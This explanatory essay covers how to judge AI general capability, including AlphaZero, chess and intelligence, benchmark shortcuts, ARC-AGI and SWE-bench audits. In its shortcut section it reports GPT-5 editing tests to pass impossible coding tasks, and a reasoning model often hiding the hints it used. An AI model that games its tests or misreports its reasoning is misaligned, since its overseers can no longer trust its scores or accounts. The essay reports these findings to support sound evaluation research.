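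Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, which start out random. At each turn the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search guided by $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$. The search produces its own probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, based on how often it explored each move. These are usually better than $\mathbf{p}$, because the search has looked ahead. When the game ends with the result $z$, training changes the parameters to make the following quantity smaller:

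$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network's predicted result is far from the actual one. If it predicted 0.2 and the player lost, the term is $(-1 - 0.2)^2$, or 1.44. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, and the last term discourages extreme parameter values. A better network improves the next search, which produces better moves to learn from. The procedure does not refer to pawns in chess or territory in Go.

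Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final results in 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. It won 91 percent of its games against the shogi champion program Elmo and 61 percent against AlphaGo Zero. In chess it searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so most of its advantage came from judging positions better.

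The Go result is more interesting than the modest score suggests, because AlphaZero did without an advantage that AlphaGo Zero had. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of a position, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training examples from every position. AlphaZero didn't use this symmetry because it doesn't hold in chess. Its type of network also suited Go, where the same local patterns matter all over the board, much better than chess, where a pawn's options depend on where it stands. The method worked anyway, which is good evidence that it did not depend on some peculiarity of Go.

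AlphaZero still needed more than the rules of each game. Its developers had to encode each game's board and moves for the network, and they adjusted two settings for each game: the amount of random exploration and the schedule for the size of training steps. It also needed a perfect simulator, to play millions of games quickly, and a clear result at the end of each one. Daylen Yang, a contributor to Stockfish, said in Scientific American's *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* that AlphaZero could learn chess knowledge automatically, at least with Google's 5,000 specialised processors.

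### A general method is different from a general system

Shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016, Nielsen wrote that the victory's importance depended on whether the technical advances behind AlphaGo would be useful elsewhere, and he believed they would. He disagreed with the many people who argued that the victory mattered because Go is harder than chess, or because it had come ten years earlier than experts expected.

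Nielsen's evidence came mostly from outside Go. DeepMind had already used a neural network to learn 49 Atari video games, and it often played them better than human experts. The older approach would have needed a programmer to work out a strategy for each game. Other researchers had trained networks to copy the style of a painting, and networks were also doing well with sound and language. Nielsen therefore saw AlphaGo as one example of a broader development, in which machines learned to recognise patterns that people recognise by intuition but can't explain.

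He also warned against concluding that general AI was just around the corner because computers could already do logic and now seemed to have intuition too. "Intuition" is a single word for many different mental activities, and a network that has learned one kind may be no good at another. He pointed out that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an excellent image-recognition network misclassify it, and that AlphaGo had needed 150,000 games, far more than a person needs.

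Sceptics replied to the more excited reactions that people could have told the same story after every earlier victory. When programs mastered draughts and chess, people could have said that searching through many options was the foundation of intelligence and that only engineering remained. When Monte Carlo programs reached a good amateur level at Go, people could have argued that professionals have the same sort of brain as amateurs, so the rest would soon follow. Similarly, IBM hoped to use Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, for medical diagnosis, but Hansen Hsu describes how it struggled with inconsistent health records and with drawing useful conclusions from new medical papers.

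This reply works well against anyone who inferred general intelligence directly from success at Go. It is weaker against Nielsen, because his case didn't rest on Go alone. Alpha-beta search also had uses outside chess, but for each new problem someone had to write a new evaluation function. Neural networks had learned several very different tasks without that step.

Distinguishing a general method from a general system resolves much of the disagreement. A *general method* is a procedure people can use to build systems for many different tasks, with new training or engineering for each. A *general system* is one finished system that can do many different tasks. DeepMind had strong evidence that it had a general method, but no evidence that it had a general system.

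| Program | What people supplied | Where the method works | What the finished program plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Rules, about 8,000 evaluation factors, grandmaster games, chess chips | Games for which experts can write a good evaluation function | Chess |
| AlphaGo | Rules, search procedure, 150,000 human games, some board features | Similar games with many records of expert play | Go |
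| AlphaZero | Rules, search procedure, board encoding, a perfect simulator | Many two-player games in which both players see everything | Whichever game it trained on |

According to Silver and colleagues' paper, they trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each of its three games (chess, shogi and Go), although DeepMind's 2018 announcement called it "a single system" that had taught itself all three. Aske Plaat writes in his textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. A person who had learned shogi would carry over at least some basics, such as taking turns.

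The two claims also support different predictions. Predicting what a program can do next week requires evidence about the system, while evidence about the method is more useful for predicting what developers will be able to build over the next several years. AlphaZero justified a substantial change in those longer-term predictions, at least for tasks with a simulator and a clear score, but many tasks have neither. Hansen Hsu cites the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who argued that learning by trial and error is too inefficient to explain human intelligence, because people can't speed up time to get more practice.

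Later events have mostly supported Nielsen's view. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without being told the rules, though again with separate training for each game. In 2022 AlphaTensor used a version of AlphaZero to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold, sometimes included among AlphaGo's successors, learned from known protein structures rather than from self-play, so it is better evidence for neural networks than for AlphaGo's particular method.

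The general systems that came later were language models. Like AlphaGo, they are neural networks that improve through a huge number of small adjustments, but they learn from text on nearly every subject people write about. As a result, one model can translate a letter, explain a contract and write a program. The method that Nielsen thought important did lead to general systems, but AlphaGo itself could not do other tasks in 2016.

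### Chess, Go and intelligence in people

Chess skill is a fairly weak guide to intelligence in people, which makes Hofstadter's mistake less understandable. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne et al., 2016) combined 19 studies with about 1,800 players. Chess skill correlated at between 0.22 and 0.25 with reasoning on unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. By comparison, the average correlation between two cognitive tests in the study by Erceg and colleagues was 0.41.

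With a correlation of 0.24, a player two standard deviations above the average player at chess would be expected to be about half a standard deviation above average in reasoning, better than roughly 68 percent of players. The correlation was 0.14 among players with an official ranking and 0.32 among unranked players. One likely explanation is that ranked players differ less from each other in ability. Another is that after years of practice, what someone has studied matters more than how quickly they learned at first.

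These figures compare chess players with each other, so they leave out any difference between players and non-players. A later meta-analysis by Sala and colleagues (2017) found that players scored about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on cognitive tests. Chess may attract people who are already good at such tests.

The evidence for Go is much thinner. Jung and colleagues (2013) compared the brains of 17 highly trained Korean players with those of 16 people who had little experience of the game. The experts' average IQ was slightly below 100 and no higher than the comparison group's. The sample is too small to settle how Go skill relates to intelligence, and most of the experts had spent their youth training for a single game, but the result doesn't suggest that great Go players must be exceptional at everything.

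Observers could have learned little about Deep Blue even from a correlation of 0.9 among people. All the people in these studies can talk, read and recognise a face, whether or not they are good at chess. They also have broadly similar brains, with the same narrow limits on memory and calculation, which they have to get around by learning what to look for. An engine that examines millions of positions a second doesn't share those limits, so it doesn't need the abilities people use to overcome them.

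It hardly makes sense to ask how well chess skill predicts general capability among chess engines. If a researcher tested fifty engines on translation, they would all score zero, so there would be no correlation with chess to calculate. Adding an engine to a table of language models creates a different problem, because it changes the correlations among all the other tasks. A task's factor loading is specific to the population in which it was measured, so the loading for chess among humans may not apply to chess engines.

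### General-purpose models at the chessboard

Language models can play chess by reading the position as text and writing a move. In August 2025 Google's data-science site Kaggle held a tournament for eight of them, without access to chess engines. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to nil in the final. The standard was low by human competitive standards. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, guessed that Grok was playing at a rating of about 800 and o3 at about 1,200. On this scale, called Elo, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

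$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a gap of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91 percent. The best human players have ratings of around 2,800, and engines are stronger still. Another entrant, Kimi K2, lost its first match quickly because it kept trying to make illegal moves.

Other tests from 2025 found similar weaknesses. *LLM Chess* tested more than 50 models against an opponent that moved at random, and many could not win consistently or even finish their games. *ChessArena* found that no model it tested could beat a program imitating a human amateur rated about 1,100. Newer models did better. When Google updated the Kaggle rankings in February 2026, its Gemini 3 models were at the top, and it reported a large improvement over the previous generation. Developers have released several more generations since, so none of these results is a good guide to how well the strongest models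 play now.

Deep Blue would easily have beaten every model in the 2025 tournament, but a win by o3 is more informative about general capability because nobody built o3 mainly to play chess. To play a whole game, a model has to keep track of 32 pieces as they move, follow the rules for dozens of turns and consider what its opponent might do. Skills like these are useful in other long tasks, so if a new model suddenly improves at chess without extra chess training, that is some reason to expect improvement elsewhere too.

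The condition about extra training is important. OpenAI's older model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at a rating of about 1,750 in tests by the computer scientist Mathieu Acher in 2023, far above Carlsen's guess for o3 two years later. But it was much worse than o3 at mathematics and programming, and ranking the two models by their chess would put them in the wrong order for nearly everything else. The older model probably played well because it had learned to continue written records of chess games. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated at least 1,800.

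Observers have stronger reasons than a chess result to call a language model general, because they have already watched the same model write code and summarise a legal document. The chess result shows how far its abilities extend to a task that its developers may have paid little attention to.

What a win shows also depends on which tools the model may use. A good coding model could write a chess engine, run it and copy out the moves. It would then beat any human, but the win would mainly be evidence that it can program and would show little about whether it can follow a chess game by itself.

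## Checking whether the task was solved by a shortcut

IBM's engineers published how Deep Blue searched for chess moves, so readers could tell that its methods wouldn't help with a crossword. Language models are harder to judge because their abilities come from training, and people can't determine those abilities from the design. A model could get the same score on a law exam by reasoning about the cases or by remembering the answers.

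A shortcut is a way of passing a test without the ability its designers meant to measure. The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020), which used it for neural networks that learn a rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. For example, a network may recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, because nearly all the cows in its training photographs stood on grass. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes that the problem is hard to fix when the data share a bias such as similar backgrounds.

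Even a moderate chance of a shortcut makes a success much weaker evidence of general capability. In the earlier example, general systems had an 80 percent chance of passing the task and narrow ones had a 2 percent chance, so a success raised the estimated probability that a system was general from 10 percent to 82 percent. If there is also a 25 percent chance that the test has a shortcut any system would find, the chance of passing becomes 85 percent for general systems and 26.5 percent for narrow ones, and a success raises the estimate to only 26 percent. If further checks reduce the chance of a shortcut to 2 percent, the estimate goes back up to 69 percent.

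### Five routes to an undeserved pass

The simplest shortcut is a cue in the question. If the longest of four answers is right 60 percent of the time, a program that always picks the longest will score 60 percent without reading anything, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the training data. If a system has memorised a question, its chance of passing is close to 1, however difficult the question is.

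Developers can also train heavily on the test's format. Even without seeing the actual questions, they can generate thousands of similar ones and train the system on them until it has learned the limited set of tricks that the test's writers use. A system built for the test in this way may pass almost as often as a general one.

When a program grades the answers, a system can exploit the program instead of solving the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing the tests in coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A solution that followed the instructions would fail, so a system could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one version of the benchmark, in some cases by editing the tests.

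The last route is brute search, in which a system generates a huge number of candidate answers and keeps one that passes some check. A narrow system is more likely to pass if it generates more candidates, just as it is if it gets more attempts at a task. Search is a shortcut only if the test was meant to measure something else, such as insight. It isn't a problem for someone who just needs a correct proof or a working program.

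### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test meant to be impossible to pass without common sense. Each question contains an ambiguous pronoun, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." A person knows at once that "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The grammar is identical in both sentences, so a program seems to need some knowledge of objects and containers to tell which one "it" refers to.

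In 2012, Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out rules for writing these questions. They warned against sentences like one about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant, and one about a racing car that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "fast" is already associated with racing cars. The questions were supposed to be "Google-proof", meaning that counting which words occur together would not reveal the answer.

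For a few years the test looked very hard. A 2016 competition offered $25,000 for a score of at least 90 percent, which is close to a person's score, and the best program got 58 percent. But in 2019 the language model RoBERTa reached 90 percent on the standard set of 273 questions, after researchers trained it on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems.

In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar and colleagues argued that this training made the result much less impressive. They gave credit only when a model got both versions of a sentence right. Random guessing gets half of single questions right but only a quarter of pairs. A program that always links the pronoun to the same noun also gets half of single questions right, but no pairs. Under this stricter scoring, popular language models without special training did no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that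 most of the progress came from training on this kind of problem.

Davis and Morgenstern came to a similar view of their own test. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), written with Vid Kocijan and others, they accept that machines had beaten the test but not that machines had acquired common sense. They draw a lesson about surrogate tasks, which stand in for abilities that are hard to test directly. The test's designers had thought carefully about word statistics but had not expected anyone to train a very large network on tens of thousands of imitation questions.

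This conclusion was about the systems of 2019. Current models can also explain why the trophy doesn't fit and suggest a way to pack it, and these abilities are much better evidence of general capability than passing the pronoun test.

### Chollet's argument that developers can buy skill

François Chollet generalised the problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that developers can give a system any level of skill at a task by using enough training data or by building in what people already know about the task. He therefore equates intelligence with how efficiently a system learns, measured by how much skill it gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

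His formula averages over many tasks and possible courses of training. Without its weights, the central part is

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system must work out beyond what the training examples provide. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Efficiency is generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose two programs reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, which gives a ratio of 2. The second has priors of 0.5 and experience of 2.5, which gives a ratio of 0.2, so the first program is ten times as efficient.

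Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can find. He therefore published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed to hold priors and experience roughly constant. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practice on one should help little with the next.

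### What happened to the ARC-AGI puzzles

For more than four years, the usual method of improving skill through more training made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the winner of the 2020 competition scored 20 percent by searching through possible programs. By early 2024, developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score was only about 34 percent. This was good evidence for Chollet's view that more training of the same kind would not be enough.

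Search scored higher. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, lists his score as 43 percent and the cost as $40,000. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing.

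ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same format but harder rules. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while language models without extended reasoning scored zero and reasoning systems stayed in single digits. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent at 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent a year later, and that the winner reached 91.25 percent.

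ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with how many people take.

| Version | What the solver must do | Early scores | Best model score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find a rule from a few pairs of grids | 20% | 98.5% |
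| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | 0% to single digits | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learn an unexplained game by playing it | Under 1% | 100% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra holds or shares the top place in each column. The list also shows that success on one version can be a poor predictor of success on the next. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, though both are supposed to measure adaptation to something new.

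Part of that gap came from the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 percent for about $26,000 when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 percent for about $19,000 with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. The 100 percent in the table was also achieved with such software. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent without it, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2 percent.

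This help with memory hardly counts as a shortcut, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Building human insight into the software is more of a shortcut. In April 2026 ARC Prize put as much of it as possible into an agent, which scored 95.3 percent on the public games. Around the same time, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored under 1 percent on a hidden set. The comparison isn't exact, since the games differed, but the agent is a clear case of skill that came from its developers' prior knowledge.

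Cheap, narrow systems also solve a good share of the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, though it scored only 7 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a program with no neural network solved 13 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Faisal mentions another small model trained from scratch that reached nearly 36 percent. None of these systems is general, so a score of 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence of generality. Scores above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 are stronger evidence, because no known system this small and specialised has come close.

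GPT-6 Astra's play is the best evidence that a machine can learn efficiently in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It needed little experience of each game. But Chollet's formula also counts prior knowledge, and a model trained on much of the internet starts with a great deal of it. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call the model generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

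Another, simpler reply to Chollet is that if general capability means breadth, a system with ten thousand skills is general, no matter how much data it took to train. A hospital that wants help with fifty known tasks can test all fifty and ignore how the system learned them.

This seems right about the finished system, but it doesn't justify inferring general capability from a single milestone. If developers trained each skill separately, success at one task is little evidence of success at a task they didn't train for. It is stronger evidence if they trained many skills together across the whole range, or if training on one task improves others. The range that matters also includes tasks nobody trained the system for, and how efficiently the system learns is still the better guide to its performance on those.

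### Fresh questions

The most direct check for contamination is to test a model on questions written after its training ended. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran models on mathematics competitions soon after the problems came out. They compared results on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American school competition, and used human results to adjust for difficulty. Most models scored roughly 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than the human results would predict.

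Questions from outside the benchmark can also help detect shortcuts. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam gave models a description of a software bug and asked which file contained it, without showing them the code. Accuracy reached 76 percent for projects in a well-known benchmark, but at most 53 percent for other projects. Models can guess some file names from the description, but that should be true for both groups, so the gap suggests the models remembered the benchmark's projects.

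A good score on new questions that don't repeat old ones rules out memorised answers, but not heavy training on the format, because next year's contest will look much like this year's. RoBERTa also did well on the Winograd questions without needing to see them in advance.

### Altered questions

Researchers can also change an existing question slightly and see whether the system still gets it right. The best-known early example is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), which changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. In one version it added an irrelevant remark, and accuracy fell by up to 65 percent, though the models it tested are now long out of date.

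The system may score lower on the altered questions because they are harder, not because it solved the originals by a shortcut. Larger numbers need more careful arithmetic, and an irrelevant remark can mislead people too. A lower score would then show only that the system has limits, which was already known.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers partial evidence on whether models rely on shortcuts. It took 279 of the hardest problems from a standard benchmark and made two versions of each. The simple version could still be solved by the original method. The hard version could not, though it often altered just as little of the text. Scores fell much more on the hard versions, by 16.5 points for OpenAI's o1-mini, for example. Those versions are also more difficult, so the drop alone is weak evidence of a shortcut. The errors are better evidence, because some models kept applying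 the original method where it no longer worked.

A comparison group helps show whether a model does worse on altered questions because they are harder or because it had memorized the originals. Suppose a model's score falls from 90 to 75 percent on altered questions, while the scores of similar models that can't have seen the originals fall from 80 to 72. Harder questions then probably explain about 8 points of the first model's fall, but not the other 7. People can also serve as the comparison group, if the researchers can afford to test them.

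If changing the names and numbers in a set of problems does not lower a system's score, the system has not just memorised answers. It may still have memorised a method for that type of problem, and only changing the problems so that the method no longer works can show this.

### Easier questions that a real solver must pass

A person who can explain what a rhyme scheme is can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same is true of language models. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 percent of their definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance, their failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing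 them. One model explained an alternating rhyme scheme correctly, then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

They argue that a few exam questions can test a whole subject because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and the questions catch most of these misunderstandings. If a machine can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may pass the same questions without understanding the rest of the subject.

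People and animals use shortcuts too. Students cram for exams, and Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that both people and models are more likely to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. So using a shortcut doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence, and it would be unfair to hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. But examiners have had centuries to learn which shortcuts students take and are still learning which ones machines take, so the same exam result supports a weaker conclusion about a machine.

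Passing many easier tasks makes a shortcut on the hard one unlikely, especially if the developers didn't know in advance which easier tasks would be used. Failing one or two is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because experts also get simple questions wrong. These seven models have successors, so their failure rates may not apply to current systems.

### Reading the working

Evaluators can sometimes detect a shortcut by reading a system's own reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3 was given an ARC puzzle only as a grid of numbers. Its reasoning referred to the colours that ARC uses for those numbers, although nobody had mentioned colours or named the test. The model had evidently met a lot of ARC material in training, so the format was not new to it, though it may not have seen that particular puzzle.

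Records of how a system worked can also count in its favour. In one maze game, GPT-6 Astra had access to a tool for running code and wrote a program for finding paths. It added rules for combat when it met guards, modelled the moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. A player learning the game would do the same, rather than try moves at random. As ARC Prize points out, the model and its tools achieved this together, and the people in its tests had no such help. For the two models that scored under 1 percent, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* drew on 160 replays and reasoning records, which can show how a system fails as well as how it scores.

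Reading a model's working can reveal a shortcut but can't rule one out, because models often leave out what influenced their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time.

### Auditing the grader

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how marking can go wrong. Each of its 500 problems is a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects. A system edits the code and passes if the edited code passes tests the system has not seen. Three software developers reviewed each problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that only 5 to 10 percent contained errors, but Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

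OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required details that the task didn't, such as a specific function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't include.

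That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 have no flaws. A system that fixes every bug correctly but can't guess the hidden requirements would score around 84 percent. A score above that is partly evidence that the system has seen the answers.

OpenAI found direct signs of this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a setting from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized content, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification number.

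Epoch AI also guards against a simpler form of cheating. It blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that follows the bug report, because it contains the human solution.

Tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed AI-written fixes for 95 of its problems. All the fixes had passed the tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half. Maintainers also consider style and long-term upkeep, so a rejected fix isn't necessarily wrong, but a pass meant less than many readers of the scores assumed.

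An audit of one benchmark doesn't carry over to its replacement. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and in July it estimated that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026). *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. If a system's lead over its rivals disappears on the cleaned-up problems, the lead probably came from flaws in the benchmark.

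## Estimating how strongly a task tracks the common factor

Once checks have made a shortcut unlikely, a success is good evidence that a system can do that task. How much it implies about other tasks depends on the task's loading, which is its correlation with the common factor. Earlier examples assumed loadings such as 0.5 or 0.9. To estimate a real one, researchers collect the scores of many systems on many tasks, correlate them, and work out how much of the agreement a single factor explains. Each step involves choices, and a bad one can make a task look much more informative than it is.

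### Choosing the systems and the tasks

The systems should be similar to the one whose success people want to interpret, so a new language model should be compared with other language models, preferably recent ones. Suppose scores on two tasks correlate at only 0.3 among models released in the same year, but the yearly averages on both tasks rise together and have twice the standard deviation of scores within a year. The correlation across all years combined is then 0.86. That figure is fine for predicting whether a 2026 model will beat a 2020 model, but far too high for comparing two models from 2026.

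Researchers also have to decide what counts as one system. Developers often offer a model with several settings for how long it reasons, and counting each setting separately makes the sample look larger than it is. Epoch AI combines the settings and keeps the best score on each benchmark, which slightly favours models tested at many settings.

The choice of tasks determines what the common factor is. Suppose a researcher uses eight coding benchmarks and two law benchmarks, with correlations of 0.8 between benchmarks in the same subject and 0.3 between subjects. Each coding benchmark then has a loading of 0.90 on the first principal component, and each law benchmark has a loading of 0.43. With eight law benchmarks and two coding benchmarks, the loadings are reversed. The loadings differ because the researcher used more benchmarks from one subject, not because that subject is closer to general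 capability.

It's also best to leave a task out of the factor when estimating its loading, because otherwise the task partly correlates with itself. If four tasks are uncorrelated, each still has a correlation of 0.5 with the sum of all four. The effect is smaller when there are dozens of tasks.

### Building the score table

The table has a row for each system and a column for each task. Percentages need some preparation, because a gain of one point means different things at different levels. Going from 98 to 99 percent halves the number of mistakes, while going from 50 to 51 percent hardly changes it. A common solution is the logit, which replaces a score $p$ between 0 and 1 with

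$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, the step from 50 to 60 percent is 0.41 and the step from 90 to 95 percent is 0.75. On a multiple-choice test with four options, researchers should first correct for guessing, so that a score of 25 percent becomes 0 and 40 percent becomes 20 percent.

The logit of 0 or 100 percent is infinite, so researchers have to replace these scores with slightly less extreme ones. The replacement is arbitrary but can affect the result. Replacing zero with 1 percent gives a logit of −4.6, while replacing it with 0.1 percent gives −6.9. If most systems score zero on a task, the choice of replacement largely determines how far the few successful systems stand out from the rest.

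A bigger problem is that most of the table is usually empty, because nobody tests every model on every benchmark. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), only 6 percent of the cells had scores. There are several ways to deal with the gaps, and all of them have drawbacks:

- **Use only complete rows.** This invents nothing, but it may leave a handful of famous models.
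- **Calculate each correlation from whatever systems the two tasks share.** This uses more of the data, but each correlation then describes a different group of systems, and the full set can be mathematically impossible for any single group.
- **Fill each gap using similar systems.** This gives a complete table, but it tends to remove exceptions.
- **Fit a model to the scores that exist.** This avoids filling gaps, but the answer depends on the model's assumptions about how tasks are related.

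Filling in missing scores can inflate the correlation between tasks, as the earlier invented table of five systems shows. System C scored 50 in mathematics but only 20 in photo labelling, and the correlation between the two tasks across all five systems was 0.30. Suppose nobody had tested C on photo labelling. The two systems closest to it on the other tasks are B and D, which scored 70 and 50 in photo labelling, so a researcher might fill the gap with their average, 60. The correlation then rises to 0.49, because C was the main exception to the pattern and the filled-in score makes it look normal.

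With the table ready, the researcher can calculate the correlations, but their precision depends heavily on the number of systems. With 40 systems, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.85. With five, the interval runs from about −0.43 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be negative.

### Spearman's method by hand

Charles Spearman's basic idea was that if tasks correlate only because they share one factor, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings:

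$$r_{ij} = L_i L_j$$

This follows from the earlier equation for a task score, in which the part that the general factor doesn't explain is unrelated from one task to the next. With three tasks, the loadings can be worked out with a pocket calculator. Suppose mathematics and coding correlate at 0.72, mathematics and translation at 0.63, and coding and translation at 0.56. Multiplying the two correlations that involve mathematics and dividing by the third cancels the other loadings:

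$$L_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}} = \frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56} = 0.81$$

So mathematics has a loading of 0.9. The same calculation gives squared loadings of $0.72 \times 0.56 / 0.63 = 0.64$ for coding and $0.63 \times 0.56 / 0.72 = 0.49$ for translation, so their loadings are 0.8 and 0.7.

The perfect fit of these numbers is not evidence for a single factor, because three loadings can nearly always reproduce three positive correlations. Sometimes this requires a loading above 1, which is impossible. Correlations of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, for example, give a loading of 1.06. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because one factor isn't enough to explain the correlations.

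A real test needs at least four tasks. Let the fourth be summarising, with a loading of 0.6. If one factor explains everything, the correlations should be:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Translation | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Coding | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Translation | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Summarising | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

There are three ways to divide four tasks into two pairs. In each case, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs should give the product of all four loadings:

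$$0.72 \times 0.42 = 0.63 \times 0.48 = 0.54 \times 0.56 = 0.3024$$

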